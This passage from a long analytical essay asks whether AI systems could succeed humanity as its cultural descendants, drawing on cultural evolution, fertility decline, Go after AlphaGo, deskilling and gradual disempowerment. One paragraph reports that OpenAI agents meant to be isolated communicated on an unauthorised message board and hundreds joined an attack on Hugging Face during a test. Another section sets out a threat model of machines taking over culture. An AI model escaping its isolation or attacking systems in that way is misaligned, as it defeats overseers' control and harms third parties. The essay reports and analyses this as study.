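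The case for cultural learning is strongest for imitation, while the origins of mindreading and normative thinking remain unsettled. Heyes herself doubts that more evidence can settle the dispute over language. In *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, Brown challenges the idea that gadgets could evolve quickly and adaptively. But both sides agree that people learn the content of their norms from others, and that human genes make children unusually ready to learn socially.

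### What a machine could inherit

If Heyes is right, successionists have a stronger case that AI systems are humanity's descendants. People would inherit much of what is distinctive about their minds from teachers and companions, who need not be relatives. A system trained on human culture might then inherit ways of thinking as well as facts. Like advocates of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, Heyes believes general-purpose learning can build specialised abilities. She also thinks reading fiction helps people understand one another, so text can pass on at least part of a gadget.

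But her theory also makes human upbringing more important. She says that people can't transmit a mental mechanism whole from one mind to another. Children build gadgets over years of play, conversation and correction, partly because they enjoy other people's attention. A language model learns from records of human life without a childhood or the starter kit. It might learn to explain why cruelty is wrong without acquiring any motive to avoid it. If nativists are right, its training would leave out even more, especially if some moral motives are genetic.

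A machine could inherit a human skill despite a different upbringing, even if it performed the skill differently. In Dehaene's study, adults who had learned to read late used a wider brain network than other readers, but they could still read. Showing that a machine had also inherited human concerns would take separate evidence, because a skilled mindreader can comfort people or swindle them.

### Tools as parts of a mind

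The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers suggest another way a machine could belong to humanity. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they argue that tools can be parts of a person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes. They compare him with Inga, who remembers the address. They argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so he already believes the museum is at that address before he looks it up.

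Clark and Chalmers count a tool as part of the mind only under certain conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without hesitation. They also suggest that he must have consciously accepted the information at some point, though they are less sure of this condition. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that a tool can help a person think without becoming part of the thinking, just as a pencil can help with arithmetic without doing it.

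Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their theory gives little support to replacing people. The notebook is part of Otto's mind because he uses it to pursue what he wants. If he dies, it becomes only a record of what he knew. An AI system that remembers or calculates for someone could be part of that person's mind in the same way, and this would continue a long human habit of thinking with tools. But a system that runs the world after people have gone would not be part of anyone's mind.

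Successionists could answer that replacement might happen gradually. Suppose Otto swaps his notebook for an AI assistant that first stores addresses, then suggests exhibitions, and eventually decides how he spends his days. The assistant could meet Clark and Chalmers's main conditions throughout, because he always has it with him and trusts it. But the more readily he trusts it, the less likely he is to notice when its choices stop being his. To stay in charge of his life, he would have to be able to disagree with the assistant and act on the disagreement.

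## Falling birth rates and the claim that culture is replacing genes

People who spend longer at school usually have fewer children. This pattern is part of the demographic transition, in which a population moves from high death and birth rates to low ones. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, births typically fall from more than five per mother to fewer than three. The transition began in most of Europe in the late nineteenth century and has since reached most of the world. *Parental Education and Children Ever Born Among Women in Bangladesh* puts the global average at about five children per woman in the 1960s and about 2.3 today.

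Biologists find falling birth rates puzzling because animals usually have more young when resources are plentiful, while people began to have fewer as they grew richer. Cooking and dairying probably spread partly because they helped people raise children, but small families have spread even though they leave people with fewer descendants. This is the most favourable case for successionists, because cultural inheritance seems to work against genetic reproduction here.

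### Prestige and kinship

Boyd and Richerson explain falling birth rates by competition for status. According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016), they argue that almost anyone can become a parent but only one person can run a company, and the effort of reaching such a position leaves less time for children. Those who succeed become "cultural parents", with more influence over other people's values than most biological parents have. For example, a teacher with no children may influence hundreds of pupils. People then copy the habits of the successful people they admire, including having small families.

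This explains the spread of small families better than their origin. Colleran points out that most such models rely on an unexplained assumption that high-status people have fewer children. In many places, high-status people used to have more. Vogl (2013), in *Differential Fertility, Human Capital, and Development*, examined surveys from 48 developing countries and found that children from larger families had richer parents before 1960 but poorer parents by the end of the century.

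Lesley Newson, Richerson and others propose that people came to want fewer children because they spent less time with relatives. Relatives, unlike colleagues and friends, have a genetic interest in one another's children. If relatives encourage births even slightly more than other people do, norms will gradually shift towards smaller families as people move to towns and talk mostly to non-relatives. In *Why Do People Become Modern* (2009), Newson and Richerson describe modernisation as a gradual abandonment of norms that favour genetic success.

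In *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) tested whether relatives give different advice from friends. They asked 379 women to imagine being Barbara, an older woman advising a younger one, Nicola, on whether to have a baby. Nicola was Barbara's daughter in some versions and her friend in others. The participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion. When Nicola's husband was dying, women who had played her mother were much less likely to favour a pregnancy than those who had played her friend. When Nicola was in a good position to raise a child, those who had played her mother were about twice as likely to favour one, but that difference was not statistically significant.

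These results only weakly support the theory. The theory depends on what people tell one another, but Barbara's relationship to Nicola made no clear difference to the replies participants wrote. It affected only their private opinions, most clearly where mothers were discouraging a birth. Newson and colleagues respond that a weak bias can have large effects as it accumulates over generations, and they present a model in which this happens.

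Newson has also compared values across countries. According to the University of Exeter, Estonians and Latvians share many British ideas about sex and marriage although they are much less wealthy, and their countries began to develop at about the same time as Britain. Richer countries that developed later have more traditional values. This suggests that norms need time to change, though Estonia, Latvia and Britain also share much European history.

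### Economic explanations

Many economists and anthropologists think people have fewer children because children have become more expensive. Where employers reward education, parents can do more by schooling two children well than by raising six without schooling. As women's wages rise, mothers lose more income by staying at home.

Mary Shenk and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation in rural Bangladesh, where birth rates had fallen quickly. They interviewed 799 women, according to *Study on human fertility models finds those based on economics* (2013). In *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models* (2013), they report that economic factors and parents' investment in children predicted family size better than death rates or the cultural transmission of norms did, and that the explanations worked better in combination.

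Other evidence shows that money affects birth rates, but not in a simple way. Chatterjee and Vogl (2016) used data on 2.3 million women in 81 countries and found that births fall during recessions, as they would if couples waited until they could afford a child. But births also fall as countries grow richer over the long run. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) reports that richer and better-educated countries have lower birth rates. Over the past 60 years, however, countries with larger gains in income, education or survival have had only slightly larger falls in births. The paper suggests that marriage and inheritance customs, along with the spread of norms, help explain why these patterns differ.

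A sudden change in norms may even set off a decline in birth rates. Public Discourse (2019) describes research by the economists Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon on the effects of a famous London trial in 1877, when prosecutors charged Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant with obscenity for publishing a book about contraception. Births then fell in Britain and also among people of British origin overseas, whose economic circumstances were different.

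Education is the hardest factor to interpret. Vogl attributes half of the reversal in his data to rising education among parents' generation, and takes this as evidence that skills had become more valuable. But schools also introduce children to teachers, books and classmates from outside the family, so education would reduce births under the cultural explanation too. Colleran suggests that different causes may matter at different stages. Studies of populations early in the transition have found little sign that people copy one another's family size, while studies of later stages, including Colleran's own work in rural Poland, have found strong effects. Economic change may therefore start many declines, which then spread through copying to people whose own circumstances have changed less.

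### How a variant that reduces births can spread

A small extension of the earlier model of copying shows when a norm can spread despite reducing births. Suppose people who prefer small families have a fraction s fewer surviving children than other people, and that children start out with their parents' preference. If p is the share of people with the preference, lower births reduce it by about sp(1 − p) in each generation. Copying with bias B raises it by Bp(1 − p). The overall change is about

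Δp = (B − s)p(1 − p)

The preference spreads if B is greater than s. If B = 0.10 and s = 0.04, the preference takes about 49 generations to rise from 5% to 50%, or nearly 1,400 years at 28 years per generation.

Real birth rates have fallen much faster than that, and by much more than 4%. One reason for the gap is that the formula allows only one round of copying per generation, but people can change their minds about family size many times before they are forty. With ten rounds per generation, the same preference goes from 5% to 50% in about three generations.

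Repeated copying matters even more when s is large. The formula is accurate only for small values, but we can directly calculate what happens to a rare preference that halves the number of surviving children. Lower births halve the preference's share in each generation, while each round of copying with B = 0.10 multiplies it by about 1.1. Making up the loss takes at least eight rounds per generation, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.1. If children learned only from their parents, such a preference would die out. Colleran describes a more detailed model, by Laurel Fogarty and colleagues, which likewise predicts that norms cannot drive a fall in births where people have little chance to learn from their peers.

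Biologists call a variant like this maladaptive, or harmful, because its carriers leave fewer descendants. It need not harm them in any other way, and a couple with two children may be healthier and happier than their grandparents were with eight. A practice can also increase a population while making its members worse off. When people took up farming, their numbers grew but their health and nutrition declined for generations. According to Waring and Wood in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, well-armed farming states still spread across most of the world. So neither B nor s shows whether a practice is good for the people who follow it.

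### Whether small families will last

Some evolutionary theorists have suggested that people who have fewer children eventually leave more descendants, because well-educated children with larger inheritances will have more surviving descendants of their own. Colleran found no evidence for this. In a 2012 study in Sweden, Anna Goodman and colleagues found that having fewer children improved the social position of later generations but reduced their number.

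If small families do leave people with fewer descendants, they can remain the norm only while their way of life keeps attracting children from larger families. A religious community that makes up 1% of a country, has twice as many surviving children per person as everyone else and keeps all of them will be half the population in less than seven generations. If half of its children leave in each generation and adopt the majority's habits, its share will hardly grow. Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, such as the Amish, have kept their birth rates high partly by limiting contact with outsiders.

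Colleran discusses a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which large families eventually become the norm again if children closely follow their parents' preferences. In the model, small families persist only if people keep inventing new ways of life that appeal to the children of large families. Genes may also push births up again. Over 140 years, women on the Canadian island of Île aux Coudres began having children at younger ages, and ScienceAlert reports that the change was partly genetic.

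The model tracks only shares of the population, so it doesn't show whether total numbers are falling. A preference for small families can reach 100% of a population that is dying out. At 1.4 children per woman, for example, each generation is about a third smaller than the last. Culture has so far depended on people to carry it, so a norm that left no people would eventually have disappeared too.

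### Culture as the main system of inheritance

In 2021 Waring and Wood proposed that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human inheritance system, and they argued for the idea again in *BioScience* in 2025. In their preprint *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, they call the decline in fertility "perhaps the strongest evidence" that culture is pre-empting genetic inheritance. They argue that if culture now matters more than genes to how people adapt, we should expect people to pass on culture at the expense of having children.

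Their argument begins with speed. As in the calculation of brain growth, they multiply a trait's heritability, h², by the strength of selection, S. They then divide by G, the time between generations, to get ΔZ, the change per year:

ΔZ = h²S / G

All else being equal, a technique that people pass on a year after learning it can change 25 times as fast as a gene with a generation of 25 years. Waring and Wood add that heritability and selection may also be higher for culture than for genes, because teachers can correct their pupils' mistakes and learners can choose the best teachers.

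They then argue that this speed reduces the role of genes, because selection has little time to favour a genetic solution to a problem that people solve within a few years. Finally, they point out that most modern solutions belong to groups. No individual could build a hospital, a sewage system or a university alone, so survival increasingly depends on being a member of a society that has them. They conclude that humans are undergoing an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which organisms that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit, as single cells did when they formed the first animals.

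Falling birth rates are weaker evidence that culture is replacing genes than Waring and Wood suggest. If couples have fewer children because school fees and housing are expensive, we can explain their behaviour without an evolutionary transition. Waring and Wood could reply that the transition explains why schools became so important. But their theory would then be compatible with nearly any immediate cause of falling births, so the decline could hardly be strong evidence for it.

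### Cultural pre-emption and caesarean birth

Other evidence of cultural pre-emption is more direct. Spectacles let short-sighted people live normally, and lactase pills let people drink milk without the gene variant that spread among dairy farmers. Culture also causes many of the problems it solves. Waring and Wood suggest, for example, that brushing keeps people's teeth in place for longer, so wisdom teeth have less room and dentists remove them.

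Caesarean birth is their most striking example. A baby too large for its mother's pelvis used to die, often along with its mother, so selection acted against narrow pelvises and very large babies. Surgeons can now save both mother and child. A daughter born this way may inherit traits that make her need a caesarean when she gives birth.

Waring and Wood say only that caesareans have relaxed selection "marginally". In 2016 the biologist Philipp Mitteroecker, whose work they cite, and his colleagues tried to estimate the effect by modelling how selection balances the advantages of being a large baby against the danger of being too large for the birth canal. They predicted that a few decades of regular caesareans had increased the rate of this mismatch by 10 to 20%, from about 3% of births to between 3.3% and 3.6%.

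This is a model's prediction, and nobody has observed the genetic change. Critics point out that obesity and diabetes also lead to difficult births. Surgeons now deliver about a fifth of the world's babies by caesarean, so even if the prediction is right, evolution explains very little of the operation's growth. In this example, culture changes which genes are harmful, but it doesn't replace genes, because babies born by caesarean still inherit their parents' DNA.

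Arthur Saniotis and colleagues draw a more alarming conclusion in a 2025 paper described by ScienceAlert. They suggest that people may need medical and technological enhancements to make up for the effects of relaxed selection. ScienceAlert notes that this resembles ideas from the history of eugenics. Their suggestion also tends to treat dependence on medicine as a defect in people, when the practical danger is losing the medicine.

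### Measuring the shift

Waring and Wood propose two measures of how far the transition has gone. One is the share of people's traits that culture determines:

T = C / (C + G)

C is the proportion of the differences between people that culture explains, and G is the proportion that genes explain. If culture explained 20% of the differences in a trait and genes explained 60%, T would be 0.25. The other measure is the share of differences in people's survival and reproduction that comes from the groups they belong to. It would be 1 if everyone within a country had the same number of surviving children, but that number differed between countries. Both measures should be near 0 at the start of the transition and near 1 at the end.

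Neither number measures how much people need their genes. Like twin studies, T leaves out anything that everyone shares. In a world of genetically identical people, genes would explain no differences and T would be 1, yet everybody would still need genes to grow a heart. The group share can also mislead, because it could fall as countries become more alike, even while culture gains influence over births. Colleran calls the worldwide move to small families one of history's most striking cultural convergences.

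Waring and Wood have not yet measured the transition. They estimate that humans recently entered its final stage, in which cultural solutions pre-empt genetic ones, but are far from completing it. They also concede that genes still play an "overwhelmingly large role" in human traits. Other biologists doubt that the transition can be completed, because people move between groups and belong to several at once. Waring and Wood reply that cultural groups can last and compete even as their members mix, much as a country can keep its institutions while absorbing migrants.

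They warn against treating any of this as moral progress, saying that a cultural superorganism, a society as tightly integrated as a single body, would not be morally better than present societies. They also say that nothing about human evolution is inevitable. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Wood says that "evolution can create both good solutions and brutal outcomes".

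### Whether culture still needs people

If Waring and Wood are right, successionists have an important point: the loss of human genes cannot be the only reason AI succession would be bad. Many people already give up genetic descendants for things they value more, and few of us think they are wrong to do so. A childless teacher, for example, may reasonably regard her pupils as her legacy.

But the teacher's pupils are people, who can enjoy what she taught them, argue with it and teach their own pupils something else. Waring and Wood also keep people in this process. They speculate that genes will eventually become "secondary structures" controlled by culture, but those genes would still hold the design of human bodies. Davison and colleagues (2021) similarly describe culture as a system much older and wider than its "individual human stewards", who depend on it to survive. Culture depends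 on people too, because a language or a law has no effect unless somebody learns it and acts on it.

Moravec's genetic takeover requires a further step, in which machines keep culture going without people. Fertility data don't show that this can happen. If it did, it would remove an old limit on harmful culture, because a way of life could continue even after it left no human descendants.

Even without machines, the transition Waring and Wood describe might have an unacceptable outcome. They expect groups to take control of reproduction from individuals through medical technology, regulation and norms about family size, somewhat as an animal's body restricts reproduction to a few specialised cells. Humans would survive but have less say over their own lives. Someone who objects to AI systems running the world could object to this for the same reason.

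Successionists might prefer a gentler version, in which people choose to have fewer and fewer children while AI systems take over their work. This comes closer to Sutton's wish for voluntary change than most forms of succession, since nobody has to die early. But a couple who decide to have one child are deciding about their own family, not the size of the next generation. Later generations can also choose to have larger families, provided they still have enough control over work, housing and schools to make children affordable. When Colleran wrote in 2016, birth rates had recently risen in some of the most developed countries, though many have fallen again since.

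## AI as a participant in human culture

Every cultural change, from handaxes to small families, has depended on some people starting a practice and others copying it. AI systems now do some of both. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine culture* that AI is changing all three processes by which culture evolves: variation (the supply of different ideas and practices), transmission (their passage from one mind to another) and selection (the spread of some in place of others).

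### Variation, transmission and selection

AI systems add to variation partly by recombining what people have already made, as when the image generator DALL·E drew an armchair shaped like an avocado. They can also find new things by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned without records of human play. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered many human strategies and found better ones.

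A chatbot transmits culture as a library does, by storing what people have written, and as a teacher does, by answering questions about it. This could help keep endangered languages in use. But language models perform poorly in languages with few written records, so people who use them to edit text in those languages may spread errors. Machines may also change the form in which people pass on knowledge. People condense what they know into rules and theories because nobody can learn all the raw data. Machines can process far more data, so scientists may have less reason to develop theories and teach them.

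Selection between people and AI works in both directions. Recommender systems choose what people see and suggest whom to follow. On X, these suggestions helped already popular users most. People also select machines by rating their answers or choosing between products, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats this as an evolutionary process in its own right. This selection gives people some influence over AI, but it may favour systems that please them over systems that tell them the truth.

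Nobody yet knows how much of today's cultural change is due to AI. Brinkmann and colleagues call this an open problem, because algorithms respond to people's choices while also influencing them.

### A new kind of library

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that large models are participants in culture and compares them to print, markets and bureaucracies. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a co-author, describes a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between people, as writing and sound recording did. Shalizi (2025) calls language models a new form of information retrieval. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a large model summarises a vast body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier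 job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

If this is right, asking whether a language model could succeed humanity is like asking whether a library could succeed its readers. This view would also weaken the claim that AI systems are humanity's descendants, since a summary of what people wrote is only a record.

Farrell and colleagues accepted that future AI systems might be agents, but in March 2025 they thought all such systems were still "very far" from human abilities. That judgement now looks wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Unlike a library catalogue, these agents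 passed information to one another and acted on it.

The 2025 paper's authors have since moved in different directions. In *AI as social technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as agents in the making. James Evans, another co-author, now combines the two views. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans still describe AI as a cultural and social technology but also call it "a new actor" that is rewriting culture.

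The older view is still right that AI's effects depend on who owns it and what rules they follow. Print led to editors, peer review and libel law only because people worked to establish them. The older view is less reassuring about displacement, because AI could displace people without being an agent. Farrell and Shalizi say that markets and bureaucracies have destroyed older and more intimate ways of life, though they have no intentions.

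### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides the best record of what happens when people learn from a machine that outplays them. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. The quality of professional players' decisions, as judged by a later program, had hardly changed since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match. Shin (2023) found that players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and that these moves became more closely linked to good play. According to TechPlugged's *AlphaGo Spurs Creativity in Human Go Players, Study Shows*, 88% of games in 2018 included a new combination of moves, up from 63% in 2015. Some of the new moves resembled neither earlier human play nor the machine's.

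But openings became less varied. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight moves in each corner of the board in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Players had developed many standard patterns for these moves over centuries. After a strong AI program became publicly available in February 2017, a pattern that professionals had almost never used soon made up 18.7% of the total. The four most common patterns had accounted for 8 to 13% for about 15 years, but their share rose to as much as 37%.

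Choi and colleagues also measured concentration by squaring each pattern's share and adding the squares. The sum is the chance that two patterns picked at random are the same, and it rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

The two findings are compatible. Players could prepare their moves with a program before the match, and began to spend less time on openings and more on the later stages, which nobody can plan in advance. The strongest professionals changed their openings most. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the programs do not explain their moves, so a player needs great skill to work out why a move is good. The study has no comparison group, but the earlier stability makes other explanations for the sudden change less likely.

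Ten years after Lee's defeat, professionals train daily by reproducing the moves AI suggests, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, plays the move AI suggests more than 37% of the time. Lee retired three years after the match. In an interview quoted in a 2026 TalkChess discussion, he said he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

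Successionists could point out that Go players learned from a superior machine and kept playing. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because people play and watch it for enjoyment. Cars did not end running as a sport, but they replaced most messengers on foot. A company choosing between a human analyst and a better, cheaper machine has much less reason to keep the human.

### Passing on a machine's discovery

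A controlled experiment shows more precisely when people keep strategies that a machine has discovered. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, paid 1,155 people to find routes through networks in which each step added or subtracted points. Most people avoided losses, but the best strategy was to accept several small losses early to reach steps worth 400 points each.

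The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had trained on 1,000 networks, while the people had practised on six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying for themselves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

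Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. Depending on the generation, about 30 to 50% of the people in mixed populations could also explain in writing that accepting losses was worthwhile, so they were not just copying moves.

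The experiment is a clear case of cultural descent from machines. By the last generation of the mixed populations, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. Yet in six of these populations the strategy did not last. Cultural descent is therefore weak evidence that anything valuable has survived, so even if AI systems are our cultural descendants, they may not preserve what is valuable in our culture.

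Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery will last among people if it is hard for them to find, easy to learn and visibly better than what they already do. They had trouble designing a task that met all these conditions. In pilot studies, people either found the strategy without help or could not learn it. In an earlier experiment, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people copied a machine's better solution, but later learners did not take it up. The successful experiment therefore shows that a machine's discovery can last among people, but not that this is common.

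### Skills that fade with use

People can also lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

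The fall probably happened because the doctors had begun to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. The study also doesn't show that patients do worse when the AI is switched on. The danger is that doctors will miss more growths when it is unavailable or wrong.

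How people use AI seems to matter. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints written with teachers' input largely avoided this harm.

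Dependence on AI can begin within months, whereas dependence on cooking took many generations to develop because it involved changes in the body. Dependence on AI is also easier to reverse, as long as someone still has the skill and can teach it.

### Theorems that nobody has learned

In mathematics, AI now produces results faster than people can learn them. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A computer program can check the proof line by line, so mathematicians can know the result is true before they understand why. Aaronson also reports an OpenAI proof that random choices give no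 extra power to computers with very little memory.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that large models only reorganise what people already know. They also support a complaint that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made in September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the others accepted that AI can solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

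STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, now requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its committee says it added the rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

A proof that nobody has studied is not yet part of cultural inheritance. Most people rely on knowledge they have never learned, as when a patient takes an antibiotic without knowing any chemistry. In that case, though, some chemists understand the drug and can teach others. If only machines understand a proof, people have inherited just a document and permission to rely on its conclusion.

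That may be temporary, because mathematicians can study the proof later, as Go players studied AlphaGo's moves. Other machine knowledge may be harder for people to learn. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has solved problems that thousands of scientists and volunteers could not solve, but Brinkmann and colleagues note that people have not gained new intuitions from it. People can still benefit from its predictions, for example through new medicines.

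People can therefore benefit from knowledge that they don't pass on to one another, but they lose the ability to extend it themselves and to notice errors in it. A proof checker can catch errors in mathematics, but no such program exists for medical or political advice. Brinkmann and colleagues also warn that AI systems increasingly learn from one another's output, which could separate machine culture from human culture. Knowledge held only by machines would be the first clear instance of the takeover Moravec predicted.

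### When culture no longer needs human carriers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if machines took over most of culture in this way. It starts from the same theory of cultural evolution as many successionists, in which harmful practices can spread as well as useful ones. Until now, all practices have needed human hosts. A practice that helped a community could spread as the community prospered, while one that did severe damage tended to disappear along with the people who followed it. This kept culture roughly compatible with human interests, although nobody designed it to.

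AI could remove this limit by producing, passing on and choosing ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about economies and states, which have had to look after people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

The formula for the spread of small families, in which a norm spreads if the copying bias B is greater than the loss of surviving children s, shows how the limit works. Suppose that machines make up a share m of those who hold and pass on ideas, that they copy freely to and from people, and that the norm does them no harm. Only the human share then suffers the loss, so the change in the norm's frequency is about

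Δp = (B − (1 − m)s)p(1 − p)

If B = 0.02 and s = 0.05, the norm dies out in a population of only people, but it spreads once m is above 1 − B/s, or 60%. It is just as harmful to people as before, but the harm is no longer enough to stop it from spreading.

This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most people get from others, and AI entertainment is cheap and easy to tailor to each person. Companies and governments that insist on using people may lose out to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect that human culture might flourish at first while losing influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and audiences while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Eventually, culture might develop in ways people could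 neither understand nor benefit from.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations and journalists wrote about them, so the persona became part of the text that companies used to train later models. Even models from other companies could easily adopt it. But people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so the case shows machines and people spreading an idea together rather than a culture that exists without people.

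The argument is a serious problem for the inference that succession is acceptable because it continues cultural evolution. Kulveit and colleagues accept that selection could favour a culture run by machines, but they call that outcome an existential catastrophe. It would also be a form of control succession that nobody chose. Each person might freely decide to use an AI adviser or companion without ever agreeing to the loss of control that resulted from everyone's decisions.

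### How strong the old limit was

Culture's dependence on human hosts has never protected people very well. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and slave-owning societies prospered for even longer. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the protection was imperfect. It mainly ruled out practices that destroyed whole communities, so individuals have owed much of their safety to argument, law and protest. These could continue if machines carried most of culture, but they would probably be weaker. Strikes, for example, have little force when employers don't need the workers.

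Farrell and Shalizi doubt such sweeping forecasts. They expect AI to become entangled with existing institutions, as local officials learn to manipulate the reports an AI system writes about them, just as they already manipulate statistics. This is a good reason to distrust precise predictions. But such struggles do not guarantee that people will keep control, and neither side has measured how quickly human influence is growing or shrinking.

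People may also notice the change and resist it. Sahoo (2026) replies in *Memetic Capture* that cultural loss goes unnoticed because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. Someone who grew up with AI companions might not miss human ones. But if even contentment counts as a sign of capture, the claim can't be tested. Lee and the Fields medallists did notice what was changing in their fields, although they had learned Go and mathematics before AI dominated either one. Sahoo's proposal to track the share of widely consumed works created mainly by people is more useful, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone feels a loss.

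### Groups that keep human learning alive

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) describe how competition might protect human learning. They distinguish people who use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, from people who use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result.

Their model builds on one by Joseph Henrich. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person available. Most fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. The size of the typical error is α, and β measures how widely the results vary. Compared with the person they copied, the average learner's skill changes by about 0.58β − α, while the best of N learners changes by about

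β(ln N + 0.58) − α

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces error (α) and variety (β), and that substitutes reduce them more than complements do. In one comparison, complements cut α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitutes halve both. The table applies these cuts to a population of 1,000, with illustrative starting values of α = 5 and β = 1.

| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the person copied |
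|---|---|---|
| none | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Each learner can expect to do best by using AI as a substitute. But if everyone does this, the population's best skill rises by only 1.2 points per generation, compared with 3.1 if everyone uses AI as a complement. In the researchers' simulations of these cuts, the population using AI as a complement overtook the one using it as a substitute after 18 generations.

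People in the model also copy the AI habits of those with higher skill. When anyone can learn from anyone, substitutes take over because their advantage is immediate. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. When people picked up AI habits mainly within their own group, the group using complements had time to pull ahead, and its habit spread to the others. This happened in one run where 85% of interactions were within groups. In repeated runs with different settings, complements won reliably only when more than about 90% of interactions were within groups.

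The result is uncertain. The model assumes that substitutes reduce error more than complements do, but the settings reported for the 85% run give both the same 20% reduction. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have seldom tested Henrich's model directly and that their own model lacks strong empirical support. The convergence of Go openings fits their assumption that AI reduces variety, but the rise in new moves later in the game does not. Boundaries strong enough to protect complements may also be hard to maintain when people worldwide use the same few AI systems. The model measures skill, so a group could win the competition without its members being any happier.

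The model's most doubtful assumption in 2026 is that only people make discoveries. In the model, AI helps people copy the best human but never finds anything new itself. The model and the disempowerment argument both rely on competition between groups, but they lead to opposite conclusions because they differ on this assumption. Groups that keep people thinking for themselves will do better in the long run if progress still depends on human variety, but if machines explore better than people, competition will favour groups that replace people with machines. After 2016, Go players invented moves that neither people nor machines had played before, but the machines remained stronger.

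## When something a lineage produces starts to reproduce on its own

If machines come to carry culture without people, successionists can still say that the culture belongs to the human lineage, because people made the machines. Biologists know of relevant cases in which a living thing produced something that then reproduced on its own. The product descends from the original lineage but does not necessarily continue it.

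The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, compares what happens to the things lineages produce. Most stay dependent on the lineage that produced them. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, the spare copy can take on a new function, but it is still passed on only when the cell divides. Tools and languages likewise last only while people keep making and learning them.

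### Cancers that became parasites

Most cancers die with the body they grow in, but a few outlive it because living tumour cells pass from one animal to another. Rainey counts these transmissible cancers as lineages in their own right, since they accumulate mutations and evolve by natural selection.

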